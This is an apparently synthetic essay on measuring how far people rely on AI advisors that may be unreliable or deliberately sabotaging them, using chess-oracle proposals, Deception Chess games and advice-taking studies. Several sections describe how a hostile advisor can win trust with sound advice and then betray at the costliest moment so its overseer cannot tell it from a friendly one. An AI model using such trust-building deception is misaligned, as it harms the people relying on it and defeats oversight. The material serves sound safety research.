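# Measuring how far people rely on AI advisors that may be unreliable or sabotaging them

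## What it means to rely on an advisor that may be working against you

Reliance on an AI advisor is the degree to which its advice changes or replaces what a person would have done alone. A doctor who forms a view of a scan, then drops it because a program flagged something else, has relied on the program. A doctor who had already reached the program's diagnosis may not have relied on it at all, even though the final decision is the same. Psychologists have studied advice-taking for decades, mostly with advisors that were honest but sometimes mistaken. Reliance is harder to measure when the advisor may be working against the person, because even its good advice can serve a harmful aim. This is a practical problem in 2026. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that when people were not told the correct answers, a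 language model that had just been wrong four times in a row persuaded them on 89% of the questions they felt least sure about, compared with 90% for a model that had been right every time.

### Reliance and trust

Reliance is a behaviour and trust is an attitude. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes the usual distinction, in which trust is a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party and reliance concerns whether people act on that party's advice. An observer can record reliance, but the participant (the person who receives the advice and makes the final decision) has to report trust, usually through a questionnaire.

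Thinking highly of an advisor and relying on it often go together, but not always. People may prefer to work alone even when they think highly of an advisor, or follow one they think little of. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists some ordinary reasons for following such an advisor, including saving time, reducing workload, avoiding risk and finding out what the system can do. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants who learned the correct answers gave a consistently wrong model 2.5 out of 7 when asked how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, yet they had adopted its answer on 61% of final questions. There is still a gap between rating and behavior, but it is a little less dramatic than it looks. The final question was the one each participant had felt least sure about, so the researchers expected about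 40% to switch by chance, and participants gave the rating after the last conversation rather than before it.

Some studies don't distinguish trust from reliance. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* treats the distance a person moves towards the advice as a behavioural measure of trust. This probably does little harm when the advisor is honest, but when the advisor is suspect, it hides people who distrust the advisor and follow it anyway, the participants a researcher would most like to find.

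*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, gives the common definitions of the two ways reliance can go wrong: over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Work on automation, such as *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), uses the older terms misuse and disuse. Lee and See also point out that reliance is a matter of degree, so treating it as on or off is a simplification.

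Classifying advice as correct or incorrect is too coarse for many tasks, such as chess. A beginner who is about to give away the queen gains by following bad advice that loses only a pawn. It is better to compare the advice with what the participant would have chosen alone. Over-reliance then means following advice that is worse than that choice, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is better. The researcher therefore has to know what the participant would have chosen without the advice.

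### The judge-advisor system

Psychologists have a standard way to find this out, called the judge-advisor system. One party (the advisor) offers an opinion, and the other (the judge, here the participant) makes the decision. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual procedure. The participant estimates a quantity, such as the distance between two cities, sees the advisor's estimate, and may then revise their own. The change from the first estimate to the second shows how much the advice counted. The advisor can be a person, a group or an algorithm, and the participant can be asked to choose between options instead of estimating a number.

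Much of this research starts from the finding that people take too little advice. If two people make independent errors of similar size, averaging their estimates roughly halves the error variance because the errors partly cancel. Moving about halfway towards the advice is therefore sensible, but people typically move only around 30% of the way. Bailey and colleagues pooled 129 datasets and found that participants moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the description of the advisor suggested poor advice, and 48% when it suggested good advice.

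The case for moving halfway toward the advice assumes, as Bailey and colleagues note in passing, that the advice is well-intentioned and independent of the participant's own estimate. A hostile advisor violates both conditions. Its errors do not cancel the participant's, because it can choose them to make the final estimate worse. Reluctance to follow advice, which looks like a bias in the ordinary experiment, may therefore be sensible, and researchers cannot use the 50% benchmark here.

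The typical experiment also leaves out any continuing relationship between advisor and participant. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, reviewed 143 articles and noted that in the typical laboratory study the two parties are anonymous and share neither a past nor a future. An advisor in such a study has no reason to build a reputation, which a saboteur's best methods require. Participants also mostly have no say in whether they receive advice.

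### Honest error and sabotage

An unreliable advisor is sometimes wrong without aiming to be. A navigation app with an old map is an example: it sends drivers down closed roads, but it does not save its mistakes for the day a driver has a plane to catch. A sabotaging advisor aims at the participant's failure and picks its advice to that end, including good advice that wins trust. ("Aims" and "wants" are shorthand here. For a trained program they stand for the result that its training rewarded.)

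A good track record is weaker evidence that an advisor can be trusted if the advisor may be working against you. Suppose a participant starts with even odds between a good advisor, right 95% of the time, and a poor one, right 60% of the time. After ten correct recommendations in a row, the odds in favour of the good advisor are (0.95 / 0.60)<sup>10</sup>, or about 99 to 1. If the alternative is instead a saboteur that gives sound advice exactly as often as the good advisor for ten rounds and then sabotages the eleventh, each correct recommendation is equally likely from either one, so the odds after ten rounds are still even. The participant has learned nothing about the advisor's loyalty, but will probably feel that they have.

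In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) built a saboteur of roughly this kind for a laboratory study in which teams played a trivia game. It acted as an ordinary, imperfect assistant for the opening rounds, then used a model of how the players' trust would change to decide when to lie.

People seem to be poor at telling the two kinds of advisor apart. After talking to a model that had steered them wrong in four straight conversations, participants in the feedback experiment by Jones and colleagues rated how likely it was that its false statements were mistakes, and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to mislead. The averages were 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. They had noticed the errors, but they could not say which explanation was right. (The model was under instructions.)

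### The chess oracle proposal

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes a chess game in which a player receives advice from an "oracle", an AI that can act only by sending messages. Before the game, a random draw assigns the player either a friendly oracle, whose goal is always for the player to win, or an "anti-aligned" one, whose goal is always for the player to lose. Both oracles are far stronger at chess than the player and the opponent. The player knows the odds of the draw but not its result.

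Miller and colleagues make the hostile oracle likely enough that always ignoring the advice beats always obeying it. A player who does better than by always ignoring it must be benefiting from judging the advice (leaving aside near-hopeless positions, where a player loses little by obeying). The messages could be a single move, several moves, or moves with reasons attached, and in one variant the player can ask questions.

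The paper is a proposal and reports no experiment. It proposes training four programs (the player, the two oracles and the opponent) by having them play a very large number of games, much as DeepMind trained its chess program AlphaZero. The opponent would train without any information about the oracles and would be as strong as the player is without help, so that any advantage from the advice would be visible. Humans could take the player's role afterwards. The player would commit to a move before receiving advice, as a check on whether it uses the advice at all.

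A hostile oracle that recommends an obvious blunder reveals its intent, and the player stops listening. It does better to steer the game towards positions where it can suggest a move that looks good but fails several moves later. It may offer strong moves first to win the player's confidence, but enough of them could leave the player in a position that wins without further help. A friendly oracle can have trouble convincing the player to follow good advice, because the best move sometimes looks bizarre to a human and a hostile oracle could say all the same things in support of a bad one.

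Miller and colleagues use a toy game to show when good advice proves good intentions. A player opens two of many doors and, before each choice, hears a suggestion from an oracle that may be friendly or hostile. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. If the first suggestion leads to the great prize, the player can trust the second (provided a friendly oracle was not too unlikely to begin with), because a hostile oracle would never give away the great prize just to influence the second choice. Now suppose one of the other doors hides a trap that springs only if the player opens that door second, and that does far more harm than the great prize does good. A hostile oracle would then give away the great prize to set up the trap, so a good first suggestion no longer proves that the oracle is friendly. Chess is probably closer to the second version, because one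 bad move late in a game can undo twenty good ones, though a large enough lead gives some protection.

### The chess terms

Chess also lets researchers score almost every decision. An engine is a program that plays chess, and an engine evaluation is its estimate of which side is better and by how much, usually measured in pawns. An evaluation of +1.00 means that White has an advantage worth roughly one extra pawn, and −1.00 means that Black does. A knight is traditionally worth three pawns and a queen nine.

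Centipawn loss is how much worse a move is than the best one available, in hundredths of a pawn, according to the engine. Suppose the participant has White, and the engine scores the best move at +0.80, the participant's initial choice at +0.50 and the advised move at −1.00. The initial choice loses 30 centipawns and the advised move loses 180, so a participant who switches has over-relied and loses an extra 150 centipawns. In another position, the initial choice might lose 210 centipawns and the advised move 20. A participant who refuses to switch there has under-relied and loses an extra 190 centipawns.

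A rating summarises a player's strength from past results. In the common Elo system, the difference between two ratings predicts the stronger player's average score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−D/400</sup>)

where D is the stronger player's rating minus the weaker player's. A lead of 200 points predicts a score of about 0.76, and a lead of 800 points about 0.99. An oracle "much stronger than the player" is one at the far end of this scale, so the player cannot hope to check its advice by out-calculating it.

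Engine evaluations can miss sabotage because they assume that both sides will play well afterwards. Miller and colleagues observe that two positions can both be draws with perfect play, even though one is trivial for a human to hold and the other offers many chances to go wrong. A saboteur could therefore recommend a move with almost no centipawn loss that leads to a position the participant cannot handle, and the engine would rate that advice as sound.

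### Following, telling good from bad, and harm

A researcher who asks how far people rely on an advisor may be asking whether participants follow its advice, whether they can tell good advice from bad (an ability called discrimination), or how much harm following the advice does. Each question needs its own measure, because the answers can differ for the same person.

In a hypothetical study, 40 participants each choose a move in 40 chess positions, making 1,600 decisions in all. They have an advisor but do not know whether it is loyal. Three of the participants each disagree with the advisor in 20 positions. For each of the three, the advised move is better than the participant's own in ten of those positions and worse in the other ten.

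| Participant | Better advice adopted (of 10) | Worse advice adopted (of 10) | Share of advice adopted | Centipawns lost by adopting worse advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 50% | 150 |
| C | 9 | 1 | 50% | 900 |

All three follow the advisor equally often, so a researcher who records only that share can't tell them apart. Yet participant A has perfect discrimination and B has none, since B adopts good and bad advice at the same rate. Raees and Papangelis criticize much of the published work for measuring how often people agree with an AI, or switch to its answer, which does not show whether they were right to.

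Discrimination, the ability to tell good advice from bad, does not determine harm either. C discriminates nearly as well as A but loses six times as much as B, because the one bad recommendation that C accepted lost a queen. With an unreliable advisor that would be bad luck, but a competent saboteur would aim for this pattern, recommending nine good moves to build confidence and saving a bad one for the position where it does the most damage.

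## Why wins and losses say little about reliance

Wins and losses are the obvious thing to record when someone plays chess with an advisor, since they are easy to collect and nobody disputes them. Researchers in other fields often measure outcomes too. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* notes that some check whether the person and the AI together do better than the person alone, instead of measuring reliance. Raees and Papangelis left several experiments out of their review because the experiments reported only accuracy, agreement with the AI or changes of mind.

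Outcome measures, such as wins, scores and the share of correct answers, record how the task went. They are weak evidence of how far the participant relied on the advisor.

### Different amounts of reliance can give the same result

The result of a game depends on how well the participant plays, how well the opponent plays, how good the advice is and how much of it the participant follows. Only the last of these is reliance, so a researcher can't infer reliance from the result without knowing the other three.

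Sometimes even that isn't enough. Suppose a sabotaging advisor recommends moves that lose 5 centipawns nine times in ten and 300 centipawns the tenth time. Its average loss is

(0.9 × 5) + (0.1 × 300) = 34.5 centipawns

Suppose the participant's own moves also lose 34.5 centipawns on average. If the participant follows the advice in a share *f* of positions, the expected loss per move is

(*f* × 34.5) + ((1 − *f*) × 34.5) = 34.5

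whatever *f* is. In the hypothetical study with 40 positions per participant, someone who follows the advisor in 4 positions and someone who follows it in 36 would both expect to lose 1,380 centipawns in total. The first will probably never play one of the saboteur's costly moves, and the second will play three or four of them.

This calculation rests on some simplifying assumptions:

- The participant follows good and bad advice equally often.
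- The participant's own moves are no worse in the positions where they follow the advisor than in the others.
- Each position stands alone, so an early mistake doesn't make later positions harder.
- Only the total number of centipawns matters. In a real game, a single loss of 300 is often decisive, while sixty losses of 5 may go unpunished.

The exact match between 34.5 and 34.5 is also a convenience. When participants differ in skill, following the same advice helps some of them and hurts others:

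| Participant's own average loss | Average loss when following 20% of the advice | Average loss when following 80% of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (stronger player) | 22.9 | 31.6 |
| 34.5 | 34.5 | 34.5 |
| 60 (weaker player) | 54.9 | 39.6 |

Heavy reliance goes with bad results among the stronger players and with good results among the weaker ones. The weaker players gain, on average, even from an advisor that is trying to make them lose.

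Without the first assumption, scores are an even worse guide to reliance. Suppose two participants' own moves lose 34.5 centipawns. One accepts all the sound advice and rejects all the bad, for an average loss of (0.9 × 5) + (0.1 × 34.5), or about 8. The other rejects all the sound advice and accepts all the bad, for an average loss of (0.9 × 34.5) + (0.1 × 300), or about 61. The first participant scores far better because they judge the advice correctly, even though they follow the saboteur 90% of the time.

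Experiments with chess engines show that the amount of advice a player follows is only loosely tied to the result. In *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess*, Keren (2026) had a weakened engine play White against an opponent of the same strength, while a far stronger engine intervened to choose a limited number of White's moves. The helper was honest and White always accepted its move, so the number of interventions equaled the amount of advice followed. White scored an average of 0.51 per game with no help, 0.512 with one intervention at a random moment, and 0.585 with up to five random interventions. A single intervention raised the score further, to 0.656, when it was saved for a moment when the strong engine's move was expected to add at least 0.205 to White's expected score.

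Keren did not test a hostile helper, but timing presumably matters at least as much for one.

Two participants who follow the same winning advice can get different results, because the outcome also depends on how they play afterwards. Keren compared engine games with human games that reached equally promising positions, and found that the humans scored about 0.08 less on average from there, because they made slips, ran short of time and handled endgames poorly.

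### Results are few and noisy

A game of chess that takes two hours produces one result. To see how many results a researcher needs, suppose participants win 50% of their games without an advisor and 60% with one. By the rating formula, this is an improvement of about 70 Elo points, which most players would be delighted with. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives the standard formula for the number of observations needed in each of two groups:

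n = (z<sub>1−α/2</sub> + z<sub>1−β</sub>)<sup>2</sup> × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

Here p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the two win rates. The symbol α stands for the chance of announcing a difference when there is none, which researchers usually set at 5%, and β for the chance of missing a difference that is real, usually 20% (this is what "80% power" means). For a two-sided test, which looks for a difference in either direction, the corresponding values of z are 1.96 and 0.84. The sum is then

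n = 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 385

or 385 games with the advisor and another 385 without. A slightly different formula in *Statistical primer* gives 388.

At two hours a game, the 40 participants would have to play for about 1,540 hours in total, or roughly 19 games each. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the formula treats every game as independent, and games played by the same person are not. Gan warns that clustered data like these carry less information than the same number of independent observations. The calculation also ignores draws, which would reduce the number of games needed because a draw falls in the middle of the scale and makes results less variable. If 30% of games were drawn and the difference in average score were still 0.10, about 267 games per condition would be enough.

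All those games would only show whether having the advisor makes a difference. Comparing how far two groups *rely* on it is much harder. Suppose the win rate rises steadily from 50% for participants who follow none of the advice to 60% for those who follow all of it. A group that follows 40% of the advice would win 54% of its games, and a group that follows 60% would win 56%. Telling those two win rates apart takes about 9,700 games per group. If the researcher records whether participants follow each recommendation, the same formula gives 95 recommendations per group. (The true number is higher, again because decisions by the same person are not independent, but it is not a hundred times higher.)

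A finer outcome measure reduces the noise. *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* (Regan, 2024) models how players choose their moves using an engine's value for each possible move, which yields dozens of numbers per game. Researchers can also use isolated positions instead of whole games. But more numbers don't help if the measure can't separate light reliance from heavy reliance, as in the example above, where the constant 34.5 was already an engine score.

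### The first game of Deception Chess

A result can also suggest the wrong conclusion. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggested testing whether weak chess players improve when they take advice from three experts, two of whom are lying. He was thinking of the hope that people could hand AI safety research to AI systems they can't trust. Some readers of the forum LessWrong tried the test with human advisors. *Deception Chess* (2023) is an account of the first game by Zane, who organised the game and was its honest advisor.

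The player, Alex, had a strength equivalent to a US Chess Federation rating of very roughly 800 to 900, and the advisors were at about 1500 to 1600. The two deceptive advisors were Adam and another forum member, Aphyer. The opponent was a chess program, Komodo 12, which Zane estimated at 1200 to 1300 on the same scale. Alex knew that two of the three advisors were working against him but not which two. He and the advisors discussed the moves in a group chat for about two and a half hours.

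Adam and Aphyer began by recommending good moves to avoid giving themselves away. White's first big mistake came at move 17, when Adam suggested a pawn advance and hardly anyone objected. Zane had missed the opponent's best reply, and then made things worse by proposing a follow-up when, according to the engine, White should have given up the pawn.

At move 21, Alex had to choose between two squares for his queen. Zane favoured the more active one. Aphyer privately agreed that it was the best move, so he tried to talk Alex out of it by inventing a danger that the queen might get trapped there and saying that the suggestion was probably a plot by Zane to help the opponent. Alex believed him and played the quieter move. When the players checked the game with an engine afterwards, they found that the queen really could have been trapped. Aphyer had accidentally saved Alex from what he later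 called a potentially game-losing blunder.

Komodo made several poor moves in a row, including giving away a pawn. At move 30, Zane recommended a pawn push that he thought would lead to a simple win, but everyone found it suspicious and Alex played something else. It didn't matter, because White was already winning easily. Adam admitted that he was lying and resigned, and Aphyer resigned in a private message.

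So the player with two saboteurs won. When Zane asked him who the honest advisor was, Alex put 70% on Aphyer.

The advice as a whole probably contributed to the win, since a player about 400 rating points weaker than the opponent should score only about 0.09 per game. Alex also thought it helped. He said that the advisors kept recommending moves that he recognised as good but would not have considered.

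We can learn very little from the result about how Alex handled the deceivers. At move 21 he fell for a lie and played the better move, so an observer who had only the results would record a success for him. If he had trusted the honest advisor instead, he would have played the worse move and might have lost, and the observer would then have recorded a success for the deceivers even though he had resisted them.

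The win also doesn't show how much Alex relied on his advisors. He believed that every move he played had been recommended by at least one of them. That could mean that he depended on them completely, or that with three people making different suggestions, somebody usually agreed with him. Nobody wrote down what he would have played alone. Aphyer, one of the deceivers, remembered a time when Adam and Zane both recommended a move. Aphyer said that it was fine but that he might play a different one, and Alex played Aphyer's move without discussing it. This is much better evidence of reliance than the final result, but we have it only because Aphyer happened to remember it.

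The opponent also strongly affected the outcome. Aphyer planned to be almost entirely honest, build up trust and betray Alex late in the game, but he overestimated Komodo and thought he had more time. He believed he could quite likely have sabotaged Alex if Komodo had held out for another 15 moves. His account may be self-serving, but it fits the danger that Miller and colleagues foresaw for their hostile oracle, which may help the player too much while gaining the player's trust. Against a stronger opponent, Alex might well have lost while trusting Aphyer just as much.

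Zane called the result a "positive update" about people's ability to discern the truth, though he worried that the skill gap was small and that the deceivers had given sound advice for half the game. Even this qualified conclusion seems too optimistic, because Alex picked the wrong advisor.

### The second game

The second game had the opposite result. Max, the player, was new to chess. His three advisors were all rated about 1900 on Chess.com, and his opponent was a weaker version of Komodo with an official rating of 1400. Conor was the honest advisor, and Blake and Henri were the deceptive ones.

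Max wasn't used to chess notation, and at move 15 he mistakenly moved the pawn next to the one the advisors suggested. At move 17, Conor strongly recommended trading queens, but Max took the deceivers' advice and brought his knight forward. The decisive moment came at move 22, when Blake suggested capturing a rook and Conor insisted that this was a horrible blunder. Max was running out of time and captured the rook immediately. His opponent took his queen, and checkmate followed at move 34.

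After the game, Max said he was sure Blake had been lying. He had not realised there were two liars, but when the organiser told him, he picked out Henri with 90% confidence. Max had lost despite being able to identify both deceivers, while the player who won had put most of his confidence in one of them. Two games can't establish a pattern, but they are enough to show that a player's result may not reflect whether he saw through the liars.

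The organiser described the short time limit and the trouble with notation as confounders, outside factors that made the result harder to interpret. One commenter disagreed, arguing that the experiment should include both because people who take advice from AI systems much more capable than themselves will also be confused and short of time. He said that preventing such errors was part of the advisors' job, and that it was also worth knowing if an honest advisor felt unable to stop to explain the notation because the player might suspect a trick. Another commenter replied that a novice who kept misreading the notation would lose even if every advisor were honest.

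I think both were right, but about different questions. Confusion and haste belong in an experiment on whether people in this situation come to harm, because they are part of the situation, but they make it harder to measure how far Max relied on his advisors. When he pushed the wrong pawn at move 15, he was trying to follow the advice, but in a record of the moves he would appear to have rejected it. When he captured the rook, he may have believed Blake, or he may have played the first move he saw as his time ran down.

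The commenters also proposed changes to make the results more informative. One suggested an opponent weaker than the player, since losing to somebody you would normally beat is better evidence that the advisors did damage. Another wanted about ten games in a row with one advisor whose goal is secret and an opponent as strong as the player, so that the player would be expected to win five without help. An equal opponent is a good idea, but ten games are far too few. If a player wins five of ten, the 95% confidence interval for their true win rate runs from about 19% to 81%.

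### What a comparison of outcomes does measure

Outcomes still matter. A hospital deciding whether to give its doctors a diagnostic program mainly wants to know whether patients will do better, and a researcher worried about sabotage mainly wants to know whether people will come to harm. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues for judging a person and an AI by their overall performance. It describes two people who classify images with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Alone, one person is right 80% of the time and the other 50%. If both follow the AI exactly when it is correct, both have near-perfect reliance by the usual definition, yet the first gets 82% right and the second 55%.

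This is a fair warning against treating a reliance score as a grade. Still, the gap between 82% and 55% comes almost entirely from what each person could do alone. Someone who saw only those figures might easily conclude that Avery was better at using the AI.

A large randomised comparison avoids many of these problems. The researcher randomly assigns participants to play with or without the advisor. With enough games, flukes such as move 21 and differences in skill and opponents even out between the groups, and the remaining difference in results is the advisor's average effect. The comparison also picks up harm that a measure of reliance would miss. An advisor that wastes participants' time or muddles their thinking can make them lose even if they reject every move it recommends.

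But an average effect is a net figure, so an effect of zero could mean either that participants ignored the advisor or that they followed it constantly and its good and bad advice cancelled out, as in the centipawn example. The two cases call for very different precautions, because a saboteur that changes its tactics could do serious harm to participants who follow the advisor but not to those who ignore it.

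A nonzero effect can also mislead. Suppose a participant would get 60 of 100 questions right alone and the advisor gets 80 right. Both are right on 45 and both are wrong on 5, so only the advisor is right on 35 and only the participant on 15. If the participant adopts the advice on 25 of the 35 questions where it would help and on all 15 where it would hurt, the final score is 45 + 25, or 70.

The participant lost 10 answers by rejecting good advice and 15 by accepting bad advice. A randomised comparison would correctly show that the advisor adds 10 correct answers, but it would not separate these two losses. Researchers would commonly infer that the participant relied on the advisor too little, because 70 is better than the participant alone but worse than the advisor alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) cites several experiments in which the overall scores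 suggested under-reliance but most of the loss came from people accepting wrong recommendations. A researcher who trusted the overall scores would encourage participants to follow the advisor more, which is especially dangerous if the advisor might be hostile.

Advice can raise people's accuracy even when they rely on it poorly. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), participants answered questions, received advice from a language model that was right half the time, and answered again. The advice raised their accuracy to 46.1%. They would have reached 62.1% if they had chosen the correct answer whenever either they or the model had it. Comparing accuracy with and without the advice would show the improvement, but not the 16 points that participants lost by following wrong advice or ignoring correct advice.

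The comparison can't show who was responsible for a particular mistake either. *Explain To Decide* (2023) argues that when a final decision is wrong, it is ethically vital to know whether the advisor talked the person into it or the person would have got it wrong anyway. Randomisation can show that a group made 20 more errors with the advisor than without it, but not which errors the advisor caused. The advisor may have caused 50 errors and prevented 30 others.

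The comparison is most misleading when the saboteur is patient, because it counts only the harm done during the experiment. An advisor that spends that time earning trust will look like a good one. If researchers had measured Aphyer by his effect on the first game, they might have rated him the most useful advisor Alex had. They would have needed to record how readily Alex took his suggestions to see how much damage he could have done with 15 more moves.

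## Designing the advisor, the advice and the task

To measure reliance directly, a researcher needs a study in which some advice is worth taking and some isn't, and participants have a real choice about which to take. Whether a study meets these conditions depends on what the researcher tells participants, what determines when the advisor gives bad advice, and which task participants work on.

### What to tell participants

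The researcher can tell participants nothing about the advisor's reliability, warn them that it may make mistakes, or give them the exact odds that it is hostile.

Telling participants nothing about how likely the advisor is to sabotage them is the most realistic option, since AI products don't come with that information. But participants then bring their own assumptions, which the researcher can't see. Monash University's *AI blind spot* describes a randomised experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers had the chance to correct an unfairly harsh grading error. They were significantly less likely to correct it when they believed an AI system had made it than when they believed another person had.

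Warning participants that the advisor may make mistakes suggests that any errors are unintentional. Participants may look out for errors, but they have no reason to expect them at the worst possible moment. The warning therefore suits a study of how people cope with sabotage they don't suspect, but it is a poor choice for testing whether they can detect it.

Miller and colleagues tell players the exact odds, so everyone starts with the same information and the researcher can work out what a sensible player would do with it. But hardly anyone outside a laboratory knows such odds, and mentioning a hostile advisor probably puts people on their guard. To see how much this matters, a researcher can randomly split the sample in half, give each half different instructions, and compare how the two groups behave.

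### One draw per game or one per decision

In the chess oracle proposal, a random draw decides the advisor's loyalty once, before the game. The researcher could instead randomise, at every decision, whether the advisor recommends a good move or a bad one.

Randomising whether the advice is good or bad at each decision isolates the effect of bad advice much better than randomising once per game. Every participant receives both kinds, so the researcher can compare how the same person responds to each. With one draw per game, 40 participants playing one game each would provide only about 20 people with a friendly advisor and 20 with a hostile one. The two groups would also soon face different positions, because the advice changes the game.

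The drawback of giving bad advice at random is that the saboteur has no strategy. The two-door games of Miller and colleagues, in which a player opens two doors and hears a suggestion from an oracle before each, show how much this matters. Suppose there are ten doors, the great prize is worth 100 and the small one 10, and the oracle has a 30% chance of being friendly. The player follows the first suggestion, then follows the second only if the first led to the great prize.

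A friendly oracle leads this player to both prizes, worth 110. A hostile one points to an empty door, after which the player ignores it and opens one of the other nine doors at random, for an average of 110 / 9, or about 12. The expected total is

(0.3 × 110) + (0.7 × 12.2) ≈ 42

compared with 22 for opening two doors at random. Economists call this a separating equilibrium: the friendly and hostile oracles behave differently, so the player can tell them apart.

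Now put a trap worth −1,000 behind one of the empty doors, which springs only if the player opens that door second. A hostile oracle does best to give away the great prize and then recommend the trap, for a total of −900. The player's rule now yields

(0.3 × 110) + (0.7 × −900) = −597

and even opening two doors at random is better, at −78. The hostile oracle has copied the friendly one's first move, which economists call pooling, and the player's evidence of loyalty has become worthless.

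If a study randomises the quality of each suggestion separately, a good first suggestion carries no information about the second. A friendly advisor then cannot show that it is reliable, and a hostile one cannot gain trust by starting with good advice. Such a study can show how people respond to bad advice, but not how they respond when it comes from an advisor that has built up their trust over an hour.

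Some researchers compromise by scripting the order of correct and wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Every radiologist saw ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much that start contributed to the drop in accuracy.

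For that, the researcher needs to vary whether the early advice is correct. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, did this with 2,784 people who checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each person checked ten figures, and the researchers randomly assigned them to see either three correct or three incorrect suggestions first. The same method would work in chess. Two groups would receive the same recommendations, but one would get the bad ones early and the other after a long run of good ones.

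### When it makes sense to follow blindly

Participants sometimes have good reason to follow an advisor that is probably hostile. Miller and colleagues give the example of a player who may open one of N doors, only one of which hides a prize. An oracle that knows where the prize is recommends a door. If the oracle is friendly with probability p, following it wins with probability p. Any other door wins with probability (1 − p) / (N − 1), because the prize is behind one of the others only if the oracle lied. The player should therefore follow the oracle whenever p is greater than 1/N. With 100 doors, for example, the player should follow even an oracle that is 98% likely to be lying.

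The same reasoning applies when the player has some idea what to do. Let *a* be the player's chance of winning alone, *f* the chance after following a friendly advisor and *h* the chance after following a hostile one. Following is better when

p > (a − h) / (f − h)

The doors are the case where a = 1/N, f = 1 and h = 0. Some invented figures for chess show how far the threshold can move:

| Position | Alone | With friendly advice | With hostile advice | Follow if the chance of friendliness exceeds |
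|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly lost | 2% | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| Level | 50% | 80% | 10% | 57% |
| Nearly won | 98% | 99.5% | 60% | 96% |

A participant in the nearly lost position has little to lose and should listen to almost anyone, but in the nearly won position they can reasonably refuse advice from someone who is 90% likely to be a friend. A participant with a fixed belief about the advisor could therefore follow it when nearly lost and ignore it when nearly won, and a careless observer would conclude that their trust had collapsed.

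The researcher should exclude such positions or mark them and analyse them separately. Miller and colleagues suggest tracking the player's own estimate of the chance of winning and comparing it with whether the advice changes the player's move. They also suggest using a game in which the player tries to maximise a final score, such as a modified version of Go, because a player who cares about the margin can nearly always still lose points. Scoring chess decisions in centipawns has a similar effect if participants know about the scoring and care about it.

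### Whole games or isolated positions

A researcher who wants to study a saboteur's tactics needs to use whole games, because they give the saboteur the chance to carry them out. The opponent should be as strong as the participant is without advice, as in the chess oracle proposal, and the researcher should check this in games with no advisor.

However, once two participants play different moves, they are no longer doing the same task. A hostile advisor that succeeds early also pushes participants into lost positions, where following almost any advice is reasonable. The early sabotage would then cause some of the reliance seen later in the game.

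Isolated positions avoid both problems, because each decision starts afresh and everyone sees the same board. After the two games of Deception Chess, Zane proposed switching to isolated positions in *Suggestions for chess puzzles*. He wanted positions with one move clearly better than all the others, preferably one that decides the game. He preferred quiet, positional moves to tactical ones (such as short forcing sequences that win material), because a player can often check a tactical solution by working it out. He also wanted the positions to be ones that advisors rated around 2000 would nearly always solve and a weaker player could not solve at all.

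The last condition is too strict for measuring reliance. A typical middlegame position has perhaps 30 legal moves. If only one is good and the participant has no idea which, the position is equivalent to the door game with 30 doors, and it makes sense to follow any advisor with more than about a 3% chance of being friendly. It is better to choose positions that participants sometimes solve on their own, which the researcher can find by testing a larger set on similar players without advice.

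Another weakness of published puzzles is that participants may have seen them before. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles*, a test for AI models, consists of 100 new positions that Epoch generated with a program and published nowhere else. Each has a single best move according to the engine Stockfish. For a companion test, *Mystery Game Puzzles*, the program sampled random games, moved forward to the middle of each and kept the states with one best move. A study of human reliance could use the same procedure, then keep only the positions that also contain a tempting mistake.

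Researchers also have to decide when to reveal the answers. Chris Land, who proposed a version of Deception Chess limited to single positions, wanted the player to learn the best move soon after choosing. This makes the game livelier and suits a study of how trust changes with experience. But each revealed answer helps the participant judge the advisor, so later decisions depend on earlier ones. Land also wanted some rounds with no deceiver, and noted that honest human advice can look deceptive when the opponent is reasonably strong. Rounds without a deceiver would let researchers measure how much good advice participants reject out of suspicion.

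### How strong to make the advisor

The gap in skill between advisor and participant determines how well the participant can check the advice. In the first game of Deception Chess, the gap was roughly 700 rating points, and the player could follow much of the discussion. A participant advised by a modern engine faces a gap of 2,000 points or more and can check very little of the advice.

One reader of the Deception Chess reports suggested studying honest advisors of graded strength before introducing any deception. A player would first play a series of games with advice from an engine of about their own strength, to establish a baseline rating for the pair. They would then repeat this with stronger engines, each no more than about 300 points above the last. Finally, they would receive advice from two engines at once without knowing which was better. At first they would see only the recommended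 moves and their scores, and later the engines' predicted continuations.

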